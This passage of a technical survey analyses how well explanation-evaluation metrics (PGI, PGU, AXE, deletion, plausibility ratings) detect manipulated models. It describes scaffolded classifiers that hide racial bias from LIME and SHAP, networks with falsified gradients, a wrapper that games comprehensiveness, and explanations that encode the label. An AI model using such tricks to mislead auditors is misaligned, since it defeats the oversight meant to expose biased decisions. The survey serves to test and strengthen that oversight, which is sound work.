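| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average change is 0.5. An attribution to race makes PGU hold race fixed, but this has no effect because the harmless rule doesn't use race. An attribution to the foil makes PGU hold the foil fixed, but the foil has nothing to do with the output before the noise. Even if noise alters the foil, the altered value is still unrelated to race. Hence

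$$\mathrm{PGU} = P(r \neq b) = 0.5$$

for every attribution. PGU ends up measuring how often two unrelated rules disagree, which contains no information about which attribution is correct. In the five cases against LIME, the published PGU for the protected attribute ranges from 0.479 to 0.534.

German Credit seems to be an exception, because PGU passed both of its cases there by about 0.05, but the details suggest that it passed for the wrong reason. In the case against LIME, an attribution to the loan rate scored 0.536, while attributions to gender and to other columns scored 0.486 and 0.483. The loan rate is a real column, not a coin flip, so adding noise to it can change how often the harmless rule outputs a 1. PGU adds that noise unless the attribution names the loan rate. This would give the foil a different score from everything else and give gender about the same score as the irrelevant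 columns, as in the published figures.

The two COMPAS classifiers designed to fool SHAP differ from the others, with PGU values around 0.1. Their detectors apparently classified most of the noisy records as real, so the biased rule still determined the predictions for those records.

### How closely PGI resembles LIME

Rawal and colleagues blame the failures on the likeness between PGI and LIME that the first section mentioned. In their view, PGI only replaces LIME's squared errors with absolute ones, so models designed to fool LIME and SHAP fool the perturbation metrics as well. In a shorter workshop version of the work, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, go further and write that a suitable choice of perturbation makes PGI emulate LIME or SHAP exactly. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform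 about equally well.)

On an honest linear model, the likeness is real. If feature $i$ has slope $w_i$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{PGI}_1 = |w_i|\,\mathbb{E}|\delta| = |w_i|\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

PGI then ranks features by the size of their slopes, as LIME does. For the loan model in the first section, a slope of 0.15 and noise of 0.1 give the PGI of 0.012 shown in that section's table.

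The objectives are still different. With absolute errors, LIME would choose the attribution $I$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,s(x') - s(x) - I\cdot(x'-x)\,\bigr|.$$

PGI is what remains when $I = 0$, so it doesn't use the sizes of the attribution's scores. A large PGI also counts in the attribution's favour, whereas LIME is fitted to make its error small.

The results don't fit the stronger claim either. A metric with LIME's objective should fail on the five classifiers built against LIME, but PGI failed on only one of those and on two of the five built against SHAP. The detector easily recognises LIME's artificial records, which have noise in every column, but often misses those PGI creates with $n = 1$, which have noise in only one. PGI is still vulnerable because, like LIME, it relies on the model's output for artificial records, but how vulnerable it is depends on the detector.

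### How AXE works

AXE uses no artificial records. Rawal and colleagues started from user studies which found that an explanation is useful if it helps people predict what the model will do. They concluded that a good attribution should identify features that can be used to predict the model's outputs. AXE makes these predictions with a *k-nearest-neighbours* classifier (k-NN), which predicts the output for a record from the outputs for the $k$ most similar records.

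The procedure takes a dataset, the model's predictions for it and one attribution per record:

1. For record $x_i$, select the $n$ features with the largest scores in its attribution, ignoring signs.
2. Drop all other columns from the dataset.
3. Fit a k-NN on the remaining columns, using the model's predictions as the labels. The true outcomes play no part.
4. Use this k-NN to predict the model's output for $x_i$, and call the result $\hat y_i$.
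5. Repeat for all $\nu$ records and compute the share of correct predictions,

$$\mathrm{AXE}_n^k = \frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{\nu}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_i = m(x_i)\bigr].$$

AXE uses different k-NN models for records with different top features, so it can give high scores to different attributions for different people. To avoid choosing $n$, a tester can compute the score for every $n$ and take the area under the curve. The scaffold experiment used $n = 1$ because each attribution listed a single feature.

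The paper illustrates AXE with 20,000 points in four equal clusters, centred at $Q = (2, 2)$, $R = (-2, 2)$, $S = (-2, -2)$ and $T = (2, -2)$. The model outputs 1 if the first coordinate $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it never uses $X_2$. For example, it outputs 1 for the point at the centre of $Q$.

For an attribution to $X_1$, AXE selects points whose first coordinate is close to 2. These are in clusters $Q$ and $T$, where the model always outputs 1, so the k-NN recovers the output and the score is about 1. For an attribution to $X_2$, AXE selects points whose second coordinate is close to 2. These are in $Q$ and $R$, where the outputs are 1 and 0 respectively, so the neighbours are evenly divided and the score is about 0.5. The attribution to $X_1$ scores higher for every $k$ up to 10,000, the number of points in $Q$ and $T$ together.

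PGI also does badly here, although nobody has manipulated the model. Noise on $X_2$ never changes the output. Noise on $X_1$ changes it only if it lowers $X_1$ by more than 2, which happens with probability $\Phi(-2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is effectively zero for $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.02 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.16 for $\sigma = 2$. With little noise, the two attributions tie at zero. With a lot of noise, PGI ranks them correctly, but more of the altered points fall between the clusters, where there is no data. Rawal and colleagues object that choosing the right amount of noise requires knowing in advance which attribution to expect. Still, PGI never ranks $X_2$ higher in this example, as it did with the scaffolded classifier.

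In the terms of Shanklin and colleagues, AXE and PGI differ in the comparisons they make and the response they reward. PGI changes the top features, holds the rest fixed, and rewards a change in output. AXE holds the top features roughly fixed, lets the rest vary as they do among real people, and rewards an unchanged output. AXE is therefore closer to sufficiency than to PGI, but it uses real people instead of edited records. It is also closely related to the conditional version of $v(S)$ from the previous section.

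### A stricter reading of the table

The published pass rule compares the protected attribute only with the foils. An auditor has no list of foils, so she needs a metric that also scores the protected attribute above the unrelated columns. The last column below, recalculated from Rawal and colleagues' figures, requires the protected attribute to score higher than both the foils and the average for other columns, and counts ties as failures.

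| Metric | Passes, published rule | Passes, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| PGI | 7 | 4 |
| PGU | 3 | 2 |
| AXE | 10 | 10 |
| Random scores, on average | 4.3 | 3.0 |

PGI fails in three cases. On German Credit against SHAP, gender and the other columns both score 0.037. On the two COMPAS classifiers built against LIME, race scores 0.006, while the other columns average 0.067 and 0.075. The biased rule ignores those other columns, so adding noise to them must have triggered the detector. PGI's four remaining passes are all on Communities and Crime, the only one of the three datasets with a continuous protected attribute. PGU still passes on German Credit against SHAP and on Communities and Crime against LIME with two foils, by margins of 0.003 and 0.001.

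AXE passes comfortably. Its smallest margin is on Communities and Crime, against SHAP with two foils, where the protected attribute scores 0.955 and the other columns average 0.781.

Even the stricter rule compares the protected attribute with an average. Communities and Crime has about 100 features, including the population shares of other racial groups, and a column that closely correlated with the white share could score far above 0.781. Readers can't tell from the published table whether any single column scored close to the protected attribute or above it.

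### What the perfect score depends on

AXE's ten passes follow almost directly from how the classifiers work. AXE never runs the model on artificial records, so the harmless rule can affect AXE's result only when the detector mistakes a real record for an artificial one. The protected attribute determines every other output. In real data, that attribute therefore predicts nearly all the outputs, while an unrelated foil predicts them little better than guessing. A tester who had confirmed that the classifiers followed the biased rule could have predicted the result without running AXE.

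The result still confirms that scaffolding alone cannot fool AXE, but ten passes are weak evidence of how AXE would do on other kinds of deception. The failures of PGI and PGU are more informative, since a few clear failures are enough to show that a metric can be misled.

The foils' AXE scores look too high. They range from 0.731 to 0.761, but COMPAS is 51.4% African-American and the foils have no relation to race, so looking up a foil should recover only about half of the outputs. This may be because the algorithm as written fits each k-NN on the whole dataset, including the record under test. If $k = 3$ and the record is one of its own three neighbours, the k-NN is right whenever at least one of the other two has the same output, which happens 75% of the time if outputs are evenly split. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't give the $k$ for this table, and with a yes-or-no foil,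 hundreds of records tie for nearest neighbour, so the record may not be among its own three. The inflated scores didn't change any ranking here, but with $k = 1$ every feature whose values are all different would score 1. A tester should leave the record out of its own neighbours.

The biased rules were also ideal for AXE because each used a single feature. A lender might instead refuse Black men and white women and approve everyone else. If all four groups were equally large, race alone or gender alone would predict only half the decisions correctly. With $n = 1$, AXE would then score any unused column slightly correlated with the decision as better than race or gender, although with $n = 2$, race and gender together would predict every decision. The experiment doesn't include a rule that combines features, as real models often do.

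AXE also ignores the signs of attribution scores and how far apart they are, because it uses only the order of their absolute values. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 get the same result as 0.51 and 0.49. Rawal and colleagues criticise agreement metrics for similarly treating very different explanations alike. In their example, the reference is a linear model with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and every attribution with two positive scores in the right order gets the same grade. Because AXE ignores signs, an attribution showing that race helped an applicant would score perfectly even if she was refused because of it.

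The choice of test matters as well. Rawal and colleagues built AXE on the on-manifold principle and then tested it on cases where that principle determines the correct answer. Shanklin and colleagues point out that showing a metric to be reliable doesn't show that it measures the right requirement, and this applies here. So does the circularity argument that Rawal and colleagues direct at other metrics. An explainer that ranked features by how well each one recovers the model's outputs through a k-NN would do very well on AXE by construction. (A later section covers attributions built to score well on AXE.)

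They also ran a broader comparison on ordinary models, with four datasets, seven explainers and eight earlier metrics. One of the explainers assigned scores at random, and a good metric should rank it last. They report that none of the earlier metrics did so reliably and that PGI and PGU ranked it particularly well. AXE gave broadly similar results for $k$ = 1, 3, 5 and 9. The comparison is useful evidence against PGI and PGU that doesn't depend on scaffolding, but it is weaker evidence for AXE, because ranking random scores last is a minimal requirement for a metric.

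Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the scaffold experiment. The workshop paper by Rawal and colleagues reports a "100% success rate" and calls AXE invulnerable to the attack, but it reprints the same results. The code is public, so a replication with a different foil, more noise or a rule based on two features would take little work.

### Criticism of fitted evaluators

The most relevant outside criticism concerns the k-NN. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, also judge an explanation by whether it helps to predict the model's outputs, but they object to fitting a flexible learner to do this. Such a learner can recover information that the explanation doesn't contain, so its accuracy partly reflects the learner rather than the explanation. Their main target is a method that trains a student model using explanations, but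 the same objection applies to AXE, which takes only the names of the top features from the attribution and uses the k-NN to learn from the data how those features relate to the output.

Selbæk and Hammer instead build a predictor from the attributions themselves. For each feature, they sort the records into about 20 groups by the feature's value and average the feature's attributions in each group, which gives a curve of how much each value adds to the output. To predict the output for a new record, they add up its values on all the curves plus a constant. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the predictor reproduces on held-out data.

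The scaffolded lender from the previous section shows how this could expose a deception. The lender refuses every Black applicant and nobody else, but SHAP's interventional values are only 0.1 for race and 0.4 for job tenure. The income columns' scores cancel out on average, so the predictor starts at 0.5, then adds or subtracts 0.1 for race and 0.4 for tenure.

| Applicant | Model's output | Rebuilt from SHAP's values | Rebuilt from race alone |
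|---|---|---|---|
| Black, short tenure | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Black, long tenure | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| White, short tenure | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| White, long tenure | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

With the four groups equally large, the mean squared error is 0.32 for SHAP's values and 0.25 for predicting 0.5 for everyone. The misleading attributions therefore get an $R^2$ of $1 - 0.32/0.25 = -0.28$, while the correct attributions get 1. This toy calculation is not from the paper, but it shows that a metric can compare an attribution with real behaviour without a k-NN. The method also uses the sizes and signs of the scores, which AXE discards. However, it adds the features' effects, so it can't fully reproduce a rule like the one that combines race and gender.

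Selbæk and Hammer also tested six metrics by damaging explanations and checking whether the scores got worse. Infidelity scores did not get worse when they shuffled an explanation's contents, and complexity and sparseness scores were better for damaged explanations than for intact ones. Their benchmark, on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, also shows that the best explainer depends on whether the features are correlated. SHAP came slightly behind partial dependence plots on independent features but led on the real datasets, whose features are correlated. A tester who uses only foils with independent features may therefore miss how a metric ranks explainers on ordinary tabular data.

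### Protected attributes and their proxies

The experiment did not test AXE with a foil that closely follows the protected attribute. The synthetic foils are unrelated to race. In German Credit, where the foil is the loan rate, looking up outputs by the foil recovered only 68% or 69% of them. Always guessing "man" would do about as well, since 69% of the applicants are men, so the loan rate seems to contain little information about gender.

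If we remove clusters $R$ and $T$ from the four-cluster example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are either both positive or both negative, which makes $X_2$ a strong proxy for $X_1$. The model still uses only $X_1$. The nearest neighbours of a point in $Q$ now come from $Q$ whichever coordinate AXE uses, so both attributions score 1, even though only one of them identifies the feature the model uses. This tie counts as a failure for AXE.

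No choice of $k$ or amount of data would fix this. If a proxy corresponds one-to-one with race, the people who share an applicant's race are also those who share her proxy value. AXE then chooses from the same neighbours and compares the same outputs whichever of the two features it uses. Any metric that depends only on the model's behaviour on real data has this limit, as do conditional Shapley values. Selbæk and Hammer's predictor also gives the same score to an attribution that puts everything on race as to one that puts everything on the perfect proxy.

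With an imperfect proxy, AXE can separate the two features only through the exceptions, the applicants whose postcode doesn't match their race. In the previous section's town, postcode matches race for 95% of applicants. If a lender uses only race, an attribution to race scores 1.00. An attribution to postcode scores 0.95 if $k$ is large enough for the majority in each postcode to decide the prediction. With $k = 1$ and the record itself left out, it scores $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, because the single neighbour may also be an exception. If the lender uses only postcode, the scores swap. In a test set of 100 applicants, about the size of German Credit's, a gap of 0.05 is a difference of five people, and a 99% proxy would reduce it to one.

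PGI can do better than AXE here if nobody has scaffolded the model. In the reduced cluster example, noise on $X_2$ still never changes the output, while enough noise on $X_1$ does, so PGI identifies the column the model reads. But it does this by testing combinations that real data doesn't contain, such as a positive $X_1$ with a negative $X_2$, and a scaffolded classifier applies its harmless rule to those records. An investigator would therefore have to inspect a lender's program itself to know whether it reads the race column.

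## Testing image and text metrics and human judgement on manipulated explanations

PGI and PGU failed on scaffolded classifiers because the noise they add triggered the harmless rule. An image classifier with manipulated gradients has no separate rule for edited images, so a metric that edits images may be able to detect that its gradient map is wrong.

### Removing pixels from a network with false gradients

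Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, trained image classifiers with the kind of penalty Heo and colleagues used. The penalty pushed the input gradients towards a block of uninformative pixels in the top left corner of every picture. The classifiers were as accurate as ones trained in the ordinary way.

Two of their datasets have a known answer. In the first, a large digit sits on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise, and the correct attribution is the large digit. The second contains chest X-rays, some of which show pneumonia. The researchers added a faint patch of noise to every X-ray labelled normal, so a network could classify the pictures by looking for the patch. To check that it did, they put the patch on the pneumonia pictures instead, and accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. A network that also used the lungs would probably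 have got some of them right. (A tester should repeat this check after the manipulation.)

The table shows how well each explainer's top pixels matched the correct region. The score is *intersection over union*, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, so 1 is a perfect match. FullGrad is a gradient method that also counts contributions from inside the network, and DiET is the researchers' own method.

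| Explainer | Digits, ordinary | Digits, manipulated | X-rays, ordinary | X-rays, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |

The manipulation clearly distorted the gradient methods' explanations, although FullGrad was fairly robust on the digits. On the X-rays, most of these methods already performed poorly without manipulation, so their results could not get much worse.

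Bhalla and colleagues then scored the same explainers with a perturbation metric that doesn't need the correct region. It replaces the pixels that an attribution ranks lowest with the dataset's average colour and measures how much accuracy the network loses. If the attribution is good, the network should lose little accuracy even when most of the picture is replaced. The researchers plot the results as curves and report that gradient-based methods did significantly worse on the manipulated networks. This is expected because a map that highlights the corner ranks the digit as unimportant, so the test removes the digit and leaves the network nothing to recognise.

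The metric can detect this manipulation because it makes large changes, while a gradient describes only very small ones. Take a network with two inputs, the brightness $u$ of a digit and the brightness $c$ of a corner, both measured from the dataset average. In one picture $u = 1$, and in every picture $c = 0$. The output is

$$s = 3u^2 - 2u^3 + 0.01\,\sin(500c).$$

At this picture the gradient is 0 for the digit and 5 for the corner, so a gradient map highlights only the corner. Here is how far the output moves when we change one input:

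| Change | Digit | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.005 |
| Shift by 0.1 | about 0.03 | at most 0.01 |
| Replace with the average | 1 | 0 |

A metric that deletes pixels identifies the digit as important. PGI does too if the noise is large enough, but with very little noise its results agree with the false gradient map. To fool the deletion metric, a manipulator would also have to control how the network responds to large changes. The next section covers attempts to do that.

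I think the result is real, but weaker than a proper validation. The drop compares two networks, and retraining may have made the manipulated one more sensitive to painted-over pixels in general. Even an ordinary network's class probabilities on the digit pictures changed by a total of 0.107 when the researchers painted over everything except the correct region. The pass condition from the first section avoids this problem because it compares two attributions for the same network. With little extra work, a tester could score the patch and the corner on the manipulated X-ray network.

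The study was also designed to promote DiET, which looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the network's output, then retrains a copy of the network so that its output is preserved when the other pixels are removed. The researchers report that DiET's perturbation scores barely changed under manipulation. But they score its attributions on the retrained copy, which was trained to withstand the edits that the metric makes. The overlap of 0.631 on the manipulated X-rays is better evidence because it is measured against the known answer, but it still describes the copy. The copy agreed with the manipulated network on 99% of the digit pictures, but two models can agree on most cases and use different features, as the earlier postcode example showed.

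### When random deletion beats the explainers

Deletion metrics can fail on more complicated pictures even without manipulation. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, deleted the 10% of pixels that each of ten explainers ranked highest, and compared the effect with that of deleting a random 10%. On handwritten digits, deleting the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients lowered the predicted class's probability by 58 percentage points, and random deletion lowered it by 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, random deletion lowered it by 65 points and the best explainer by only 53. On a third dataset, Tiny ImageNet, random deletion beat nine of the ten explainers.

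They think this happens because the edited pictures are off-manifold. A separate detector classified 64% of the CIFAR-10 pictures with deleted pixels as unusual, compared with 10% of the originals. So a tester who uses a deletion metric on photographs should always include a random ranking, because if the random ranking scores best, a bad score for a misleading map doesn't mean much.

He et al. propose three *trend tests* that use only pictures the network has learned to handle. Two use a backdoor, a small white square that the network learns to associate with a chosen class.

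- The first test saves the network at several stages while it learns the backdoor. As the probability of the chosen class rises, the attribution should cover more of the square.
- The second uses the finished network and reveals the square a tenth at a time. Again, coverage and probability should rise together.
- The third uses no backdoor. It records how much the training loss changes between saved stages and how much the attribution changes, and the two should shrink together.

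Each score is the correlation between the two trends. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.62 over the three tests and Occlusion averaged 0.71. Occlusion slides a blank square over the picture and records the effect.

The backdoor means the correct answer is partly known, but the tests rely on the network using more of the square as more of it appears. A network that needed only one corner of the square would invalidate the second test. Correlation also ignores the size of the change. An attribution whose coverage of the square rose from 1% to 5% in step with the probability would score a perfect 1, even though it always missed at least 95% of the square. The third test doesn't check which pixels the attribution highlights. Scores can also differ sharply between tests. In the researchers' illustrative examples, plain gradients score 0.979 on the first test and −0.880 on the second.

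The published trend scores also do not show how the tests would handle a deceptive explanation. He et al. manipulated explanations by altering pictures as Dombrowski et al. had, but they did so to study stability and did not run the trend tests on the results. Most explainers were vulnerable to the manipulation. On CIFAR-10, LIME and a rule-based method called Anchor resisted it, but they averaged only 0.51 and 0.23 on the trend tests. Their resistance is also uncertain, because the researchers attacked only plain gradients and Integrated Gradients directly and reused the altered pictures on the other explainers.

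The first trend test would probably catch the corner manipulation above. A map fixed in the top left would never cover a square in the bottom right, so its coverage would be constant and the correlation would be undefined. The tester would have to count an undefined correlation as a failure.

The researchers also checked their tests on a case where they had a fairly good idea of the right answer. They trained a network on aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. It was 90% accurate on the backgrounds alone and 58% on the objects alone, so they treated the background as the correct explanation. A variant of Integrated Gradients that marked the sky scored better on the trend tests than plain Integrated Gradients, which marked both the sky and the plane. But when the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the network's prediction seems to have matched the background in only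 about 65% of the pictures. The object therefore mattered too, and the map that marked both may have been more accurate than its score suggests.

### Text that flips the prediction

Manna and Sett score an explainer by how much its attribution changes when an altered sentence flips the prediction, a metric they call *adversarial sensitivity*. They made the alterations by swapping in synonyms, misspelling words, or changing details such as names and numbers. If $\tau$ is the rank correlation between the attributions for the original and altered sentences, the score is

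$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2},$$

which is 0 when the ranking stays the same and 1 when it reverses. They average it over many sentences and treat a high score as good. The table gives their results for movie reviews classified by BERT, a widely used language model, with synonyms as the alteration.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Adversarial sensitivity (high is better) |
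|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

LIME and SHAP score well on every metric, but the ranking of the gradient methods depends on the metric. Plain gradients beat Gradient × Input on both deletion metrics but do much worse on adversarial sensitivity. Manna and Sett attribute this reversal to the deletion metrics, which assume that words matter independently and produce nonsensical sentences.

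Their own metric has a problem that they don't discuss. Two unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0, which gives a score of 0.5, so random attributions would beat plain gradients by a wide margin. An attribution scores well above 0.5 only if its ranking roughly reverses when the prediction flips.

As the earlier loan example showed, a prediction can flip without a change in reasoning. The score then depends on how the explainer treats signs. Suppose a model adds up a fixed weight for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In "great acting, dull plot", the weights are 2.0, 0.3, −1.8 and −0.2, so the total is 0.3. Replacing "great" with "good", which has a weight of 1.5, lowers the total to −0.2 and flips the prediction. An explainer that reports support for the predicted class then reverses every sign. Its ranking changes from great, acting, plot, dull to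 dull, plot, acting, good. Every pair changes order, so the score is 1. If the explainer ignores signs, the ranking changes from great, dull, acting, plot to dull, good, acting, plot. Only one of the six pairs changes order, so the score is 0.17.

Both explainers described the same simple model correctly. Plain gradient maps often drop the sign, which may be why they did so badly in the experiment, although I can't confirm this from the published scores.

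The alterations were also designed to fool the classifier, not the explainers, so the results don't show how the metric would score a deliberately misleading attribution. An explainer rigged to name the same foil every time would correctly get a low score, but one rigged to produce noise would get 0.5, which is higher than the score for an unmanipulated gradient map.

### Why human annotations can reward a misleading attribution

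Anyone who looked at a map highlighting the corner would see that something was wrong, and the map would also score badly against human annotations. But as explained in the first section, comparison with annotations can't detect a misleading attribution that looks sensible, such as one that highlights the lungs in a chest X-ray.

They can even reward it. A plausibility metric has the form

$$q(x, e) = \mathrm{overlap}\bigl(e,\, h(x)\bigr),$$

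where $e$ is the attribution and $h(x)$ is the set of features that annotators marked for input $x$. The model doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. Suppose one lender refuses an applicant because of her debt and another refuses the same applicant because of her race. If annotators mark debt, the metric gives the debt attribution the better score for both lenders, so it is right about the first and wrong about the second. Annotators who marked race would only reverse the two results. No fixed set of annotations can pass both cases.

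On the X-rays, a radiologist would mark the lungs, so a false map of the lungs would score better than a correct map of the noise patch. The deletion metric could still detect the false map, because painting over the patch removes the only thing the network uses.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) describes scoring maps against human expectations as a typical flaw in this field and calls it a confirmation bias. He et al. similarly point out that such tests assume the model reasons as people do. Plausibility is still worth measuring if the question is about people. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had participants mark the parts of seven artworks they considered relevant to labels such as "convex mirror", then rank maps from seven explainers. This design suits the study's aim of finding out how well the maps match what people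 see as important.

### Scores that stay the same after an attack

An experiment in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (Nur and Sadat, 2024) appears to support this criticism. Nur and Sadat made tiny changes to 189 photographs to mislead a standard image classifier, and the stronger of their two attacks reduced its accuracy from 89.94% to 45.50%. They compared each explainer's map with an outline of the object, which a segmentation model had drawn and they had checked by hand. The overlap barely changed, falling from 34.7% to 32.8% for Grad-CAM, from 19.8% to 19.5% for SmoothGrad, and from 24.8% to 24.6% for LIME. Nur and Sadat suggest that these metrics may not be sensitive enough to detect the attack.

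But the attack targeted the predictions and did not require the explanations to change. A network can misclassify a dog as a wolf while still relying on the part of the image that shows the dog. If the maps still highlighted the dog, the unchanged overlap scores were correct.

The maps may also have moved without affecting the scores. Suppose the dog fills 45% of the picture and a map marks 15%, all of it on the dog's head. The overlap is 15/45, or one third. If the attack moves the whole map to the dog's tail, the overlap is still one third. Ghorbani and colleagues found that even random noise replaced most of the top-ranked pixels in gradient maps, so this is quite possible here. Comparing the maps directly before and after the attack would show whether they moved.

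The study's two scores rank the explainers differently. SmoothGrad came last on overlap and first on average pixel-by-pixel error, with or without an attack. This experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a metric can detect a misleading explanation. Such a test requires confirming first that the explanation changed and then that the change made it wrong.

### What people trust

People who read explanations don't usually have annotations to compare them with, and instead decide whether the model seems reasonable. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how easily an explanation can mislead such readers, using bail decisions and 47 law students who knew something about how bail works.

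The students first said which of 37 features of defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted to include.

The classifier was a list of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. The researchers also wrote three explanations of it, each a simpler-looking rule list that reproduced its predictions on nearly all defendants. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

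| What the students saw | Agreement with the classifier | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted features only | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same classifier. Leaving race and gender out of the explanations was enough to turn most students from rejecting it to accepting it, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender.

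The groups had only about ten people each, so 9.1% is probably one student out of eleven. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is still far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could be. The study therefore gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that adding the wanted features increased trust further.

In this dataset of about 32,000 real defendants, the most misleading explanation matched the classifier's predictions almost as often as the one that named race and gender (see the agreement column), because other features carry much of the same information. A metric that scores explanations by how well they reproduce predictions on real data would therefore barely separate the two. The same proxy problem limits AXE.

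Two differences make it risky to apply the trust figures directly to attributions. The students saw rules for a whole model, while an attribution gives scores for one decision. They were also asked whether they trusted the model, not whether the explanation was accurate. It is reasonable to distrust a model that openly uses race, but the students couldn't tell from a single explanation that something was missing. Six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that being able to ask for more explanations helps.

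Newer studies collect similar judgements. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from three versions of an image classifier, without knowing which version had produced each map. They rated on a five-point scale whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings show which maps people like, but the students had no way of knowing whether a map was correct, so a convincing false map could get the highest rating. *When AI Persuades* (2026) is closer to testing deception. Its participants see either a correct answer with a valid explanation or a wrong answer justified in the same format, and the researchers measure whether participants trust the wrong answer too much. However, the explanations are written arguments, and the deception concerns the answer, not what the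 model relied on.

Researchers could test attributions more directly with a manipulated model. They could show half the participants the correct attribution for a refused applicant, in which race is the reason, and the other half the misleading one, in which the reason is debt. Both groups would then predict the model's decision for a second applicant who differs only in race. The researchers could check these predictions against the model's actual output instead of relying on how much participants trusted the explanation.

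## Models and explanations built to score well on a metric

The adversaries described so far tried to mislead an explainer or a reader, and any metric failures were side effects. A company that knows which metric its auditor uses can target the score directly. It might change how its model responds to the metric's edits, or leave the model unchanged and write attributions that score well on the metric. If it also runs the evaluation, it can choose the settings.

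### A wrapper that recognises deleted words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency run a text model on a review without its top-ranked words, and then on those words alone. Neither input looks like anything a reviewer would write. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by putting a wrapper around an ordinary text classifier. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, and NLP stands for natural language processing.)

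The wrapper contains a detector, much like the one in a scaffolded classifier. Hsia and colleagues trained it on three kinds of input: complete texts, the words a given explainer had ranked highest, and the texts without those words. It also learned which label each fragment came from. The wrapper then responds as follows:

- For a complete text, it returns the original model's output.
- For the top-ranked words from a text with label $y$, it gives $y$ a probability of 1.
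- For what remains of a text with label $y$, it gives $y$ a probability of 0.

In the paper's example, a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, but only 40% confident without the top-ranked words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 40% to zero and leaves the output for the full review at 70%. This raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible value at that confidence.

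The table shows comprehensiveness before and after wrapping, for movie reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each explanation consisted of the top-ranked 10% of words. "Attention" ranks words by weights that the language model computes as it processes the text.

| Explainer | Movies, original | Movies, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
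| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The predictions on complete texts stayed the same, as did the explanations. (The row for random words is identical for both datasets, for sufficiency as well, which looks like a copying error.)

Sufficiency improved much less, by an average of 0.05 on the movie reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. It had little room to improve on the reviews, because the original model was already about 86% confident when given only the top words. The paper reports that the wrapper raised this confidence to 100%. That can't be true for every explainer, since the scores for attention and Integrated Gradients still show lower confidence on the top words than on the whole review.

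With the wrapper, random words scored 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without it. So a high comprehensiveness score doesn't show that an explanation is good, and a company could use the wrapper to climb a leaderboard. But the two scores come from different models, so comparing them doesn't test the pass condition. To test it, a tester would train the wrapper to favour a misleading attribution, then score the correct attribution on the same wrapped model. The correct attribution's score might also rise if the detector recognised its deletions too.

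The claim that the explanations stay the same also might not hold for every method. Attention uses only the complete text, so the wrapper doesn't affect it. LIME and Integrated Gradients run the model on artificial inputs, so either could give a different attribution if an auditor ran it on the wrapped model.

### Explanations that carry the answer in a code

A company can also game a metric without changing the model. An *encoding explanation* signals the predicted label through its choice of features, whether or not the model used them. Suppose a model diagnoses either pneumonia or a cold, and its explanations name the patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Anyone who knows the code can recover the diagnosis from the word "height" without learning how tall the patient is. A metric that rewards explanations for predicting the output could give these explanations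 a perfect score.

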